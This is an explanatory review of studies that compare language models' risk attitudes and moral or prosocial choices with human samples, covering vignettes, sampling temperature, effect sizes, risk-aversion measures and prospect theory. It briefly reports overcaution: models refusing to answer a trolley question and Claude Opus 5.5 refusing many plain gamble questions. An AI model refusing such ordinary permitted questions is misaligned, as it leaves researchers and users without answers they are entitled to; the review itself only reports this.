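# Risk and Prosocial Choices of Large Language Models Compared with Human Samples

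## What it means to compare a model with a human sample

A vignette is a short written scenario that ends in a choice or a rating. Psychologists and economists have used vignettes for decades to study how people decide. One vignette may offer a choice between a sure sum of money and a gamble for a larger one. Another may describe a threat to five people and ask whether it is right to harm one person to save them. Researchers now give vignettes to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and compare the models' answers with those of a human sample, which are called the human baseline.

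Researchers compare models with human samples for two main reasons. Many people ask models for advice or let them act on their behalf, so it is useful to know whether a model is more cautious or generous than people are. Some social scientists also hope to use models in place of human participants. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) calls the resulting data "silicon samples". A difference between models and people may matter for one purpose but not the other. For example, a model that gives everyone the same answer may still be a good adviser even though it is a poor substitute for a varied population.

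### From prompt to coded answer

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) used a typical gamble in which option A paid 5,000 with a probability of 0.80 and otherwise nothing, and option B paid 3,500 for certain. In their prompt (the text that a model receives), they said there were two options with different payoffs and uncertainties, asked for "A" or "B" only, and then listed the options. They sent each version of the prompt ten times, and each query, made in a fresh session, is called a run. They recorded the letter chosen, marked replies without a usable choice as invalid, and calculated the share of valid runs that chose each option. For the human baseline, 360 people in the United States saw the same pairs of options and chose the one they preferred.

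Interpreting the choice requires the expected value of each option, which is the average of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Option A has an expected value of 0.80 × 5,000 + 0.20 × 0 = 4,000, and option B has one of 3,500. When expected values are equal, a risk-averse chooser prefers the safer option, a risk-seeking chooser prefers the riskier one, and a risk-neutral chooser is indifferent. Someone who takes B therefore shows risk aversion, because they give up 500 in expected value for certainty. Someone who takes A may be risk-neutral, risk-seeking or only mildly risk-averse. A choice between options with equal expected values is more informative. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 took the gamble in 99% of trials when the gamble had the higher expected value, in 3% when the sure option did, and in 28% when the two were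 equal. Only the last figure shows a preference for safety. A finer measure is the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that a chooser values as much as the gamble.

Answers to moral vignettes are harder to code. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever and diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, mentioned the problem by name, asked "Should I pull the lever?" and demanded a yes or no. Of 100 replies from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, Himmelreich coded 14 as Yes, 17 as No, 48 as Other (the model discussed the dilemma without a clear answer) and 21 as N/A (it refused).

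The share of runs that favoured pulling the lever is 14% of all runs, but 45% of the 31 runs with a clear answer. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* handled refusals differently, by sending the model a standard follow-up message that asked it to pick one of the options. This gives an answer for every vignette, but some of the answers were given under more pressure than the human participants faced. Any of these rules may be defensible, but a reader needs to know which one produced the percentage.

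### Choosing, advising and imitating

The same vignette can put a model in different roles. It can choose for itself, advise a user, or imitate a person.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, had models choose for themselves in the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other receives what is left. They began the prompt with "You are a helpful assistant" and asked the model how it would divide $100. Himmelreich's "Should I pull the lever?" is a request for advice. To have a model imitate people, researchers usually give it a description of the person or group, a stimulus such as a vignette, and the questionnaire, according to *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025). Some studies use more than one role. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive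 biases in moral decision-making*, asked models to emulate people's decisions or to advise on them.

The persona assigned to a model can determine whether it gives more or less than people do. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), a model gave away 49.1% of the money in an allocation task when it had a generous persona and 22.1% when it had a selfish one. People in the dictator role give about 28% on average.

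Less obvious differences in wording also matter. In a separate investment task, Wang and colleagues told models to act as "a human decision maker" and to find solutions that "maximize your payoff", so a model that chose the highest payoff may only have been following instructions. When Himmelreich replaced "Should I pull the lever?" with a question about whether pulling it is morally permissible, GPT-4o's Yes answers rose from 14% to 99%. Himmelreich attributes the low figure to refusals triggered by the request for advice. That cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o also answered Yes in every run when the prompt still asked for advice but described the scenario in full instead of naming it. It is also unclear whether any of these answers reveals a model's values.

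### Kinds of model

Developers first train a base model, which only learns to predict text. Given a vignette, a base model continues it the way similar texts tend to continue. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it on example conversations and rewarding the kinds of reply that human raters prefer. A reasoning model gets additional training, usually with rewards for solving problems, so that it works through a problem at length before answering.

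Ge and colleagues compared 20 language models with people and with a hypothetical chooser who always takes the option with the higher expected value. They used correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of figures rise and fall together. Among the leading commercial models, the reasoning models correlated with the hypothetical chooser at 0.86 or more, and the conversational models at less than 0.5. None of these commercial models correlated with people at more than 0.42. Comparisons between related open models suggested that training for mathematical reasoning accounts for much of the difference between the two types.

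Post-training can matter for moral vignettes as well. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reported that Cheung and colleagues found two biases in the chat version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that were absent from its base version. A finding about "language models" is therefore hard to use without the model's name and kind, such as base or chat.

### Level, effect and spread

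Studies often report whether a model is "human-like", which can refer to three different things. The level is the average answer, such as whether 60% of runs choose the gamble when 60% of people do. The effect of a manipulation is how far the answers move when the researcher changes something in the scenario, such as the size of a loss. The spread is how much answers vary among runs or among people.

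A model can match people on one of these and fail on the others. If a model gives away exactly $28 of $100 in every run, it matches the level of the average human dictator but has no spread. If people choose option A 30% of the time in one scenario and 50% in another, and a model chooses it 70% and 90% of the time, the effect is identical but the model's level is 40 percentage points too high in both. Ge and colleagues therefore used the mean squared difference between the two sets of choice rates to compare level, and correlation to measure how closely the rates moved together.

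Cheung and colleagues' work contains a real case of matching levels with different effects. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. Four models also chose it about half the time when it required action. When being altruistic meant doing nothing, they chose it 99.25% of the time. A study that used only the first wording would have found models and people alike. (The preference for harm through inaction over harm through action is called omission bias.)

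In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, Brousse and Radpour (2026) asked for ratings, from 1 to 5, of how able a person seems in sentences about everyday tasks that contained "even" or "only". People's ratings averaged 2.07 for "even" and 4.31 for "only", while Llama 3.3 70B averaged 1.41 and 5.00. Both rated the person as more able with "only", but the difference was larger for the model, which answered 5 in every run with "only".

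A model whose choices vary about as much as people's may still choose differently from them. Wang and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of choices in five economic decisions, as a fraction of the range of possible answers. It was 0.231 for people, 0.218 for the small model Llama 3.1 8B, 0.054 for GPT-4o and 0.030 for DeepSeek-V3. Yet Llama did worst on a test of whether a model's choices look typical of people, failing in two games, while GPT-4o passed in all of them. The test comes from Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *A Turing Test*, who point out that a player who always made the most common human choice would never lose, so a model can pass with no variety in its choices.

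### Why 100 runs are not 100 participants

Runs of one model differ because the model's output is partly random. At each step the model assigns a score *z* to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the software draws one token:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

*T* is the temperature, which researchers can often set. Suppose a model can answer only "A" or "B", and its score for "A" is 3 points higher. It answers "A" in 100% of runs at a temperature of 0, 95% at 1, and 82% at 2. No temperature makes "B" the more common answer. If the scores are 10 points apart, the model still answers "A" in over 99% of runs at a temperature of 2.

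Temperature can spread out a model's answers only if the model's probabilities were already divided among them. This helps to explain results that seem to conflict. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) found that temperature was one of the causes of reduced variance in models' answers, while Brousse and Radpour varied it from 0 to 2 and saw almost no change.

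People's answers differ because of factors such as their experience, income and beliefs. Mei and colleagues describe the variation in a chatbot's answers as variation within one subject, and the variation in a human sample as variation between subjects. For example, a sample of 100 people might include 70 who would always help a stranger and 30 who never would, while a model might help with a probability of 0.7 in each run. On a single vignette, 100 runs of the model may produce the same yes-or-no count as the 100 people, so the count cannot show this difference. On a second, similar vignette, the same 30 people refuse again, while the model's new answer in each run is unrelated to its previous one.

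Running the same model more times does not reproduce the full variation among people. In *CogGym* (2026), going from 5 to 50 runs of Google's Gemma 4 26B did not materially improve its fit to human answers, and repeated runs recovered only a fraction of the human variation even for models that tracked the human average reasonably well. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) tested whether different models could stand in for different participants, using 34 models on a word-listing task, and found that no model or combination of models covered the full human range.

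### Effect sizes and significance tests

Suppose that 70 of 100 people and 95 of 100 runs of a model choose the helpful option in a vignette. The simplest effect size is the difference of 25 percentage points. Another is the odds ratio, which is about 8.1 here because the odds of helping are 95 to 5, or 19, for the model and 70 to 30, or 2.33, for people. The model is only about 1.4 times as likely to help, so the odds ratio should not be read as a ratio of probabilities. Odds ratios grow quickly when one of the rates is near 100%, as models' rates often are, and if all 100 runs had been helpful, the odds ratio would not be finite.

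To compare ratings, researchers often divide the difference between two averages by a standard deviation. The low spread of models' answers can distort this measure. If people average 4.0 with a standard deviation of 1, and a model answers 4.5 every time, the difference is 0.5 human standard deviations. Using a standard deviation pooled equally from both groups raises it to 0.71, only because the model's answer never varies.

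If the people and the runs had the same underlying rate of helping, a gap at least as large as the one between 70% and 95% would appear in samples of this size about three times in a million, by a standard significance test (p ≈ 0.000003). The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from roughly 15 to 35 points. Sampling chance is therefore a poor explanation for the difference. Using 10,000 runs instead of 100 would only shrink the margin of error from 10 points to 9, since most of the uncertainty comes from the human sample.

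The test covers one model, one wording and one occasion. Himmelreich notes that the runs are not independent observations for any broader claim, because they all come from the same source. In Himmelreich's data, GPT-4o answered Yes to the original trolley prompt in 30% of 1,000 runs on 5 March 2026. Nine days later, the same version of the model answered Yes to the same prompt in 14% of runs. The sampling error was about 3 points for the first figure and 7 for the second, so a researcher could not have anticipated the 16-point drop from either. Himmelreich suspects that changes in OpenAI's serving systems caused it.

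A tiny p-value also doesn't establish what caused a difference. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) sent the trolley prompt 1,000 times each to GPT-4o and to the reasoning model o1-mini. GPT-4o answered Yes in 41.5% of runs and o1-mini in 99.2%, a difference far beyond chance, and they asked whether better reasoning makes models more inclined to sacrifice one person for several. Himmelreich then found that GPT-4o-mini, which is not a reasoning model, answered Yes in practically every run of the same prompt, and that GPT-4o did so too under two other wordings. GPT-4o and o1-mini did differ on the original prompt, but a model did not need o1-mini's reasoning ability to answer Yes.

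Comparing effect sizes across studies is harder still. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) reviewed fifteen studies of models and people in strategic games and found that the direction of the differences was very consistent, with models generally fairer, more cooperative or closer to game theory's predictions. The sizes of the differences could rarely be compared, partly because many studies took their human baseline from older literature instead of running the same experiment on people. Even when the human data are fixed, the researcher's choices can change the result. When Cummins varied the set-up used to generate silicon samples, the correlation between their pattern of answers and the human pattern ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, a range that a significance test on any single set-up would not have shown.

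## How risk-averse models are compared with people

Most studies of models' attitudes to risk use tasks that economists developed for people. The tasks measure risk aversion on different scales, and the same model can appear risk-averse on one task and risk-neutral on another.

### Measures of risk aversion

Suppose someone can choose between a sure number of tokens and a gamble with a 50% chance of paying 20 tokens and otherwise nothing, so its expected value is 10 tokens. If they choose the gamble when the sure amount is below 7.5 tokens and the sure amount when it is above 7.5, their certainty equivalent is 7.5 tokens. The risk premium is the expected value minus the certainty equivalent, which here is 2.5 tokens, or 25% of the expected value. A risk-neutral person has a premium of zero, and a risk-seeking person has a negative one.

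A premium describes a single gamble. To compare choices across different gambles, economists usually assume a formula for how much an amount of money is worth to the chooser, known as a utility function. A common choice is constant relative risk aversion (CRRA):

$$U(x) = \frac{x^{1-r}}{1-r}$$

Here *x* is the amount and *r* is the coefficient of risk aversion. When *r* is 0, twice the money is worth twice as much, and the chooser is risk-neutral. When *r* is positive, each extra dollar is worth less than the one before, so the chooser is risk-averse. When *r* is negative, the chooser is risk-seeking. "Constant" refers to the assumption that *r* stays the same whether the gamble is over ten dollars or ten thousand.

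In the example, the utility of 7.5 tokens must equal the average utility of the gamble:

$$7.5^{\,1-r} = 0.5 \times 20^{\,1-r}$$

Solving this gives 1 − *r* = ln 0.5 / ln 0.375 ≈ 0.71, so *r* is about 0.29.

The best-known way to estimate *r* in people is the price list in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (Holt and Laury, 2002), which consists of ten choices between two gambles. Option A pays $2.00 or $1.60, and option B pays $3.85 or $0.10. Both options have a 10% chance of the higher payment in the first row, and this chance rises by 10 percentage points per row to 100%. Option A has the higher expected value in the first four rows and option B in the other six, so a risk-neutral person chooses A four times and then switches to B. Someone who chooses A six times before switching has an *r* between about 0.41 and 0.68.

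When the payments were a few dollars, about two-thirds of Holt and Laury's participants chose A more than four times, and their coefficients centred on a range of about 0.3 to 0.5. A person in that range would value the 20-token gamble at between 5.0 and 7.4 tokens. The chooser in the example, who values it at 7.5 tokens, is about as risk-averse as the least cautious people in that range.

The bomb risk task needs only one decision. A player sees 100 boxes, one of which contains a bomb, and decides how many to open. Each opened box earns $1, but the player gets nothing if one of them contains the bomb. A player who opens *k* boxes avoids the bomb with probability (100 − *k*)/100, so the expected value is *k*(100 − *k*)/100. This is highest, at $25, when the player opens 50 boxes. Opening fewer than 50 shows risk aversion, and a player with a coefficient of 0.29 would open about 41.

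All of these tasks involve only gains, and people often choose differently when they can lose money.

### Studies with human samples

Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, used lottery surveys from four cities, with 64 participants in Sydney, 997 in Hong Kong, 101 in Dhaka and 145 in Nanjing. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-mini each participant's age, gender, education, income and city and asked the models to answer as that person. They ran every choice three times and kept the majority answer. They then estimated *r* separately from the real and simulated answers.

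| City | People | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.420 | 1.387 | 0.641 |
| Hong Kong | 0.765 | 1.620 | 0.509 |
| Dhaka | 0.310 | 0.825 | 0.802 |
| Nanjing | 0.130 | 0.357 | 0.229 |

In all four cities, GPT-4o was more risk-averse than the people it imitated. The other model, o1-mini, was more risk-averse than the participants in three cities but less risk-averse than them in Hong Kong. Song and colleagues nevertheless summarise both models as more cautious than people.

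The differences are large in practical terms. One gamble in the Sydney survey paid 20 or 0.5 with equal probability, for an expected value of 10.25. The participants' average coefficient implies a certainty equivalent of about 7.3, compared with 5.6 for o1-mini and only 1.7 for GPT-4o.

When Song and colleagues repeated the Hong Kong and Nanjing simulations with Chinese prompts, which they expected might suit the participants better, all four estimates moved further from the human ones. GPT-4o's coefficient for Nanjing rose from 0.357 to 0.951. For Hong Kong, o1-mini's fell from 0.509 to 0.390, further below the participants' 0.765, so Chinese prompts did not always make the models more cautious. Song and colleagues suggest that the Chinese prompts gave worse results because the models learned mostly from English text, but they did not test this explanation.

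When imitating the participants, GPT-4o overestimated how cautious they were, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use it in place of survey respondents. The results are weaker evidence of what GPT-4o would choose for itself. The instruction to compare the expected income with "the potential risks" may also have made the models more cautious.

The human baselines also differ widely. The Nanjing survey used the same payments as Holt and Laury's list, yet its participants were close to risk-neutral. GPT-4o's estimate of 0.357 was too high for the Nanjing participants but would have been ordinary among Holt and Laury's. The Dhaka participants were all male taxi drivers. Whether a model is more risk-averse than people can therefore depend on the human sample chosen for comparison.

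In the bomb task, Wang and colleagues had four models choose for themselves and compared their choices with human data from Mei and colleagues. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B were more risk-averse than people. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5 7B were less so, because they mostly opened 50 boxes.

In the bomb task, opening 50 of the 100 boxes gives the highest expected value, but 50 is also the halfway point. DeepSeek-V3 opened exactly half the boxes in every run, and it also contributed exactly half of its money in a game about a shared project. It may have calculated the best answer to the bomb task, or it may tend to answer "half". A version of the task in which the best choice is not half the boxes would help separate these explanations.

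The answer format also affected the models' choices. Wang and colleagues tested four models on five kinds of decision, and 11 of the 20 results changed significantly when the models picked from a list of 21 options instead of freely choosing a number.

### From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.6

GPT-4o and o1-mini both date from 2024, and OpenAI's newer models are much closer to risk neutrality. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, tested five generations of them at the research organisation Rethink Priorities. They asked each model to choose between the 20-token gamble described above and a sure amount of 5 to 15 tokens, in one-token steps, and presented each choice 50 times. The standard prompt did not tell the model to maximise its tokens. They fitted a curve to the share of runs in which the model took the sure amount, and used the sure amount at which the curve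 crossed 50% as the certainty equivalent.

Among the full-size models, the certainty equivalent was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The gamble has an expected value of 10, but Mikaelson and colleagues count 9.49 as perfect risk neutrality because the sure amounts change in whole-token steps. A risk-neutral model prefers the gamble to 9 sure tokens and is indifferent between the gamble and 10. If it then chooses the sure 10, its answers switch between 9 and 10, and the fitted curve crosses 50% at about 9.5.

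The method cannot distinguish a risk-neutral model from a very slightly risk-averse one, because any true certainty equivalent between 9 and 10 (a coefficient between 0 and about 0.13) would produce the same answers. Even so, GPT-5.6 was clearly less risk-averse on this gamble than Holt and Laury's range predicts for people. GPT-4.1, with a coefficient of about 0.29, was just outside that range.

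The trend was less regular among the smaller models. GPT-4.1 mini was slightly risk-seeking, at 10.02, while GPT-5.4 nano, at 7.06, was more risk-averse than GPT-4.1. By GPT-5.6, all three sizes were within half a token of risk neutrality.

Mikaelson and colleagues think that newer models increasingly decide by calculating expected values and choosing the option with the higher one. In support, they found that older models came closer to risk neutrality when the format made the calculation easier, for example when the prompt asked them to explain their thinking. But most older models could already do the arithmetic. When they chose against expected value in more detailed scenarios, most had stated an expected value at least 93% of the time, and it was rarely wrong. GPT-4o was an exception, at 52%. In most model families, the newer models acted on the figure more often.

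Some developers' models have not moved in this direction. Mikaelson and colleagues also gave models from several companies gambles in dollars with no story attached. The table below converts their results for a 50% chance of $400, which has an expected value of $200. The row for people applies Holt and Laury's range of coefficients to this gamble, which their participants never faced.

| Chooser | Certainty equivalent | Risk premium | Coefficient *r* |
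|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $190 | 5% | 0.07 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $190 | 5% | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $185 | 8% | 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $172 | 14% | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $165 | 17% | 0.22 |
| Kimi K3 | $137 | 32% | 0.35 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $123 | 38% | 0.41 |
| People (converted) | $100–149 | 26–50% | 0.3–0.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | $65 | 68% | 0.62 |

A risk-neutral model would score $190. Five of the eight models were less risk-averse than the human range, two fell within it and one was more risk-averse. GLM-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick were also more cautious on bare gambles than their predecessors. Opus 5.5, the newest Claude model in the study, is not in the table because it too often refused to answer, including up to a third of the time on some bare gambles.

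Mikaelson and colleagues point out that a chooser may take the sure amount because they dislike uncertainty or because they have little use for a larger sum. People have bills to pay and plans for their money, but it is unclear what use a model has for dollars or tokens. In any comparison of the two, the same risk-aversion coefficient may therefore mean different things.

### Stability and stakes

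A measured risk attitude is useful for predicting behaviour only if it stays the same when the question changes in irrelevant ways. Mikaelson and colleagues reworded the token gamble in 37 ways, including legal language and the style of a detective story. They also tried 31 added sentences, such as "It is a Tuesday." They varied the order of the options, the answer format, and whether they showed all the sure amounts together or asked about each one separately.

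None of the changes moved the certainty equivalents of Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol or Grok 4.6 by more than 0.19 tokens. For the rewordings and added sentences, this excludes the most variable fifth of the versions. For Claude Opus 5, the corresponding shifts were 0.86 tokens for the rewordings, 0.95 for the order of the options and 1.46 for showing the sure amounts together or separately. The last shift is about three-quarters of the difference between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6. Opus 5 has the highest figure of the four models on every measure, and higher figures mean less stability, although Mikaelson and colleagues describe it as more stable than the other three.

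Stability on one gamble does not guarantee the same attitude at higher stakes. In another test, the gamble paid either half or one and a half times its expected value, and Mikaelson and colleagues raised that expected value in steps from $10 to $10 million. Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick stayed within 4% of neutrality throughout. The other four models became more cautious:

| Model | Premium at $10 | Premium at $10 million |
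|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0% | about 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 10% | about 24% |

These premiums can't be compared directly with the 24% that GPT-4.1 showed on the token gamble, because that gamble could leave the chooser with nothing, whereas this one always pays at least half its expected value. A risk-aversion coefficient of 0.29 produces a premium of about 25% on the token gamble but only about 4% here. GPT-5.6's 8% premium corresponds to a coefficient of roughly 0.6, above Holt and Laury's range. The coefficient is about 1.1 for Gemini and Opus 5 and about 1.9 for Sonnet 5. A model that is risk-neutral over $10 can therefore be quite cautious over $10 million, so a single constant coefficient can't describe its choices at both stakes.

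Poor arithmetic cannot explain the models' caution, because the prompt stated the gamble's expected value. People also become more cautious as stakes rise, but Holt and Laury found that this happened mainly when the payments were real. Multiplying hypothetical payments by up to 90 made little difference to their participants' choices. The four models were offered only hypothetical money, yet they became more cautious as the stakes rose, as people do with real money. They may have learned this from human writing about large sums. Mikaelson and colleagues also suggest that post-training may teach models to be more careful when a decision has greater consequences, but they do not know which explanation is right.

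### Twelve risk-averse models

A study from July 2026 reached a different conclusion about models in general. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested twelve models and found that every one was risk-averse. They described pairs of investment portfolios by expected return and standard deviation (a measure of how widely the returns vary) and required the model to answer with a single letter. They assumed that a model values a portfolio as

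$$V = \mu - \beta(\sigma^2 + \mu^2)$$

where *μ* is the expected return, *σ* is the standard deviation and *β* measures risk aversion. A risk-neutral model has a *β* of 0 and always picks the higher expected return. The estimates ranged from about 0.003 for two Qwen 3 models to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B, and GPT-4o's was 0.007.

Suppose portfolio A has an expected return of 6% and a standard deviation of 10%, and portfolio B has 10% and 30%. With GPT-4o's *β*, A is worth about 5.0 and B 3.0, so the model should choose A. With the Qwen 3 models' *β* of 0.003, A is worth 5.6 and B 7.0, so they should choose B. GPT-4o and the Qwen 3 models would therefore put a client's money in different portfolios, even though they all count as risk-averse. *β* is not on the same scale as *r*, and Buchanan and Foster had no human sample, so their estimates do not show whether the models were more or less cautious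 than people.

The models' choices were consistent in some respects. They always preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk, and they rarely preferred A to B, B to C and then C to A. But irrelevant details affected their choices. When the two portfolios were identical, GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet almost always chose the same letter, whereas an unbiased model would choose each letter half the time. Buchanan and Foster corrected for this by presenting every pair in both orders.

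The effect of a third option was harder to correct for. Adding a portfolio that is clearly worse than the other two should not change the preference between them. GPT-4o scored 0.30 on Buchanan and Foster's index, where 1 means no change. This means that the odds between the original portfolios changed by a factor of more than five. Such a change matters most when the two are close in value, because a strong preference can weaken considerably without reversing.

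Consistency also depends on how researchers present the choices. In each of 25 rounds, Wang and colleagues had models divide points between two accounts, only one of which would pay out. They scored how well the decisions fitted some stable set of preferences, with 1 as a perfect fit. GPT-4o scored 1.000 and Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.980, while averages in comparable human experiments range from 0.881 to 0.980. When the researchers put all 25 rounds into one prompt, GPT-4o's score hardly changed, but Qwen2.5 7B's fell to 0.739.

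### Task, model or method

The twelve models that Buchanan and Foster found risk-averse are mostly different from those that Mikaelson and colleagues found nearly risk-neutral. Buchanan and Foster excluded reasoning models, and their commercial models included GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Mikaelson and colleagues also found risk aversion in older models. GPT-4o was risk-averse in all four studies described here, so the studies largely agree about models of its generation.

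Measured risk attitudes also depend on the task, and no single description fits all the results for Qwen3 8B. Buchanan and Foster found it mildly risk-averse. In Mikaelson and colleagues' tests, it was risk-neutral over 20 tokens and nearly so in the stakes test. But when offered a bare gamble in dollars that would pay nothing at worst, it took the sure amount every time, however small.

Models may be more risk-averse about investments than about other choices. Mikaelson and colleagues found that a story about a pension fund made GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash strongly risk-averse, though both were close to risk-neutral in almost every other scenario. Much writing about investing recommends caution, and models could draw on that advice when a prompt mentions portfolios and returns. This could have affected Buchanan and Foster's results, because all their prompts described an "annual financial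 portfolio".

The remaining difference is how the models answered. Buchanan and Foster wanted to measure the preference a model has before it reasons, so they allowed only a one-letter answer. Mikaelson and colleagues found that early OpenAI models were more risk-averse when they gave only an answer. This could explain some of the risk aversion in Buchanan and Foster's results, but probably not the neutrality of GPT-5.6. Its average of 9.49 includes runs in which it answered directly, so those runs cannot have been far from neutral.

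The age of the models and the choice of task therefore explain most of the disagreement, and the answer method probably explains less. A direct test would be to give GPT-5.6 the portfolio choices and allow it to answer with only one letter. If it chose the higher return regardless of risk, the difference would come mainly from the models, but if it became cautious, the investment task would be the more likely cause.

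### How training changes risk attitudes

Post-training may be one source of models' caution. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) found in *AI as Decision-Maker* that training models to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more risk-averse. A model that learns to avoid harmful answers may also learn to avoid options that could turn out badly.

Post-training as an assistant cannot be the only influence on a model's caution. GPT-5.6 and GPT-4.1 both went through it, but GPT-5.6 is closer to risk-neutral on small gambles. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 are both recent assistants, but they differ in how cautious they are and in how much wording affects their choices. The details of post-training probably matter more than whether a model has had it.

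Buchanan and Foster showed that developers can also set a risk attitude deliberately. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, training the finished model further on a narrower goal. They trained one copy to lower *β* from the original 0.009 to a nearly risk-neutral 0.0001, and another to lower it to 0.0045. When they tested the copies on new portfolio choices, the estimates were 0.00009 and 0.0046. Both copies also became less sensitive to which letter stood for which portfolio, but the more cautious copy reacted more strongly to an irrelevant third option than the original model did. The training and the tests used the same kind of portfolio question, so it is not known whether the new attitudes would carry over to a price list or the bomb task.

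## Whether models share human reactions to losses and framing

Gambles with only gains cannot show how someone reacts to losses. People often refuse a coin toss in which they could win slightly more than they could lose. They may also choose differently when the same outcome is described as a loss instead of a gain. The best-known explanation of both patterns is prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979.

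### Prospect theory

The theory assumes that people value gains and losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, and not their total wealth. A common form of its value function is

$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{\alpha} & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ -\lambda(-x)^{\alpha} & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

Here *x* is the gain or loss. When the exponent *α* is below 1, the second $100 matters less than the first, for losses as well as gains. The parameter *λ* measures loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. A *λ* of 1 gives them equal weight.

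Suppose a coin toss costs $100 on heads and pays *G* dollars on tails. If *α* is 1 and *λ* is 2, a person is indifferent between tossing the coin and walking away when

$$0.5\,G - 0.5 \times 2 \times 100 = 0$$

The possible gain must therefore be at least $200. This person would refuse the toss if the gain were $190, even though its expected value would be $45. With the best-known human estimates, a *λ* of 2.25 and an *α* of 0.88, the gain must be at least about $251.

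Prospect theory also replaces each probability *p* with a decision weight. One common formula is

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

When *γ* is below 1, small chances count for more than they should and large ones for less. With a *γ* of 0.8, a 10% chance counts as about 14% and an 80% chance as about 73%.

The value function can also explain the framing effect, a change in choice when only the description of the options changes. In Tversky and Kahneman's outbreak problem from 1981, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saves no one. Most people prefer the certain option. When the description instead gives 400 certain deaths or a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths, most prefer the gamble.

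With an *α* of 0.88 and unweighted probabilities, saving 200 people for certain has a value of 106, compared with 93 for the gamble. When the outcomes are described as deaths, the certain option has a value of −195*λ* and the gamble −186*λ*, so the gamble is better. Because *λ* multiplies both values, it does not affect which is higher. A framing effect is therefore not evidence of loss aversion, which shows up clearly only in gambles that mix gains with losses.

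### Separate gambles over gains and losses

Ge and colleagues gave 20 models and 360 people three pairs of gambles:

| Pair | Option A | Option B | Expected values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33.00 and 32.64 |
| 2 | 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 and 3,500 |
| 3 | 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 and 0.80 |

Each pair had two versions, one with the amounts as winnings and one with them as losses. The prompt either stated the odds or listed 20 or 100 past payoffs generated from them. Ge and colleagues also varied the order of the options and whether the model had to explain its choice, which made 324 questions per model.

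The leading reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to a hypothetical chooser who always maximises expected payoff. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the closest to people of the leading commercial models, with a correlation of only 0.42.

The choice of gambles helps explain why these models' choices differ so much from people's. All three pairs resemble classic problems in which people often reject the option with the higher expected value. People's choices had a correlation of just 0.14 with those of a hypothetical chooser who always maximised expected payoff, so a model that did the same would also correlate with people at 0.14. That model could match people much more closely on everyday gambles, where more people take the option with the higher expected value.

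Ge and colleagues also report that conversational models were sensitive to gain or loss framing, while reasoning models and people were much less so. People may still have shown the pattern that prospect theory predicts. Winning 3,500 and losing 3,500 are different outcomes rather than two descriptions of the same one, so a consistent chooser may switch options between the versions. Their consistency measure gives a higher score to choosers who switch in this way.

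For example, suppose 80% of people take the certain 3,500 when the amounts are gains, and 80% take the gamble when they are losses. This kind of reversal, which prospect theory predicts, gets a perfect consistency score. A chooser who maximises expected payoff and switches in the opposite direction also gets a perfect score. The score falls when someone favours the same option, such as the certain amount, in both versions. A low score for conversational models is therefore not evidence of a human-like framing effect.

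The three pairs cannot measure loss aversion either, because none of them mixes gains with losses. When Ge and colleagues fitted the standard formula to choices with stated odds, they got a *λ* (the loss-aversion parameter) of 66 for people and 1,000 for GPT-5.1, the highest value their procedure allowed. A version of the formula without *λ* fitted about equally well. They treat the extreme *λ* estimates as a problem with the method, and neither number measures how much people or GPT-5.1 dislike losses.

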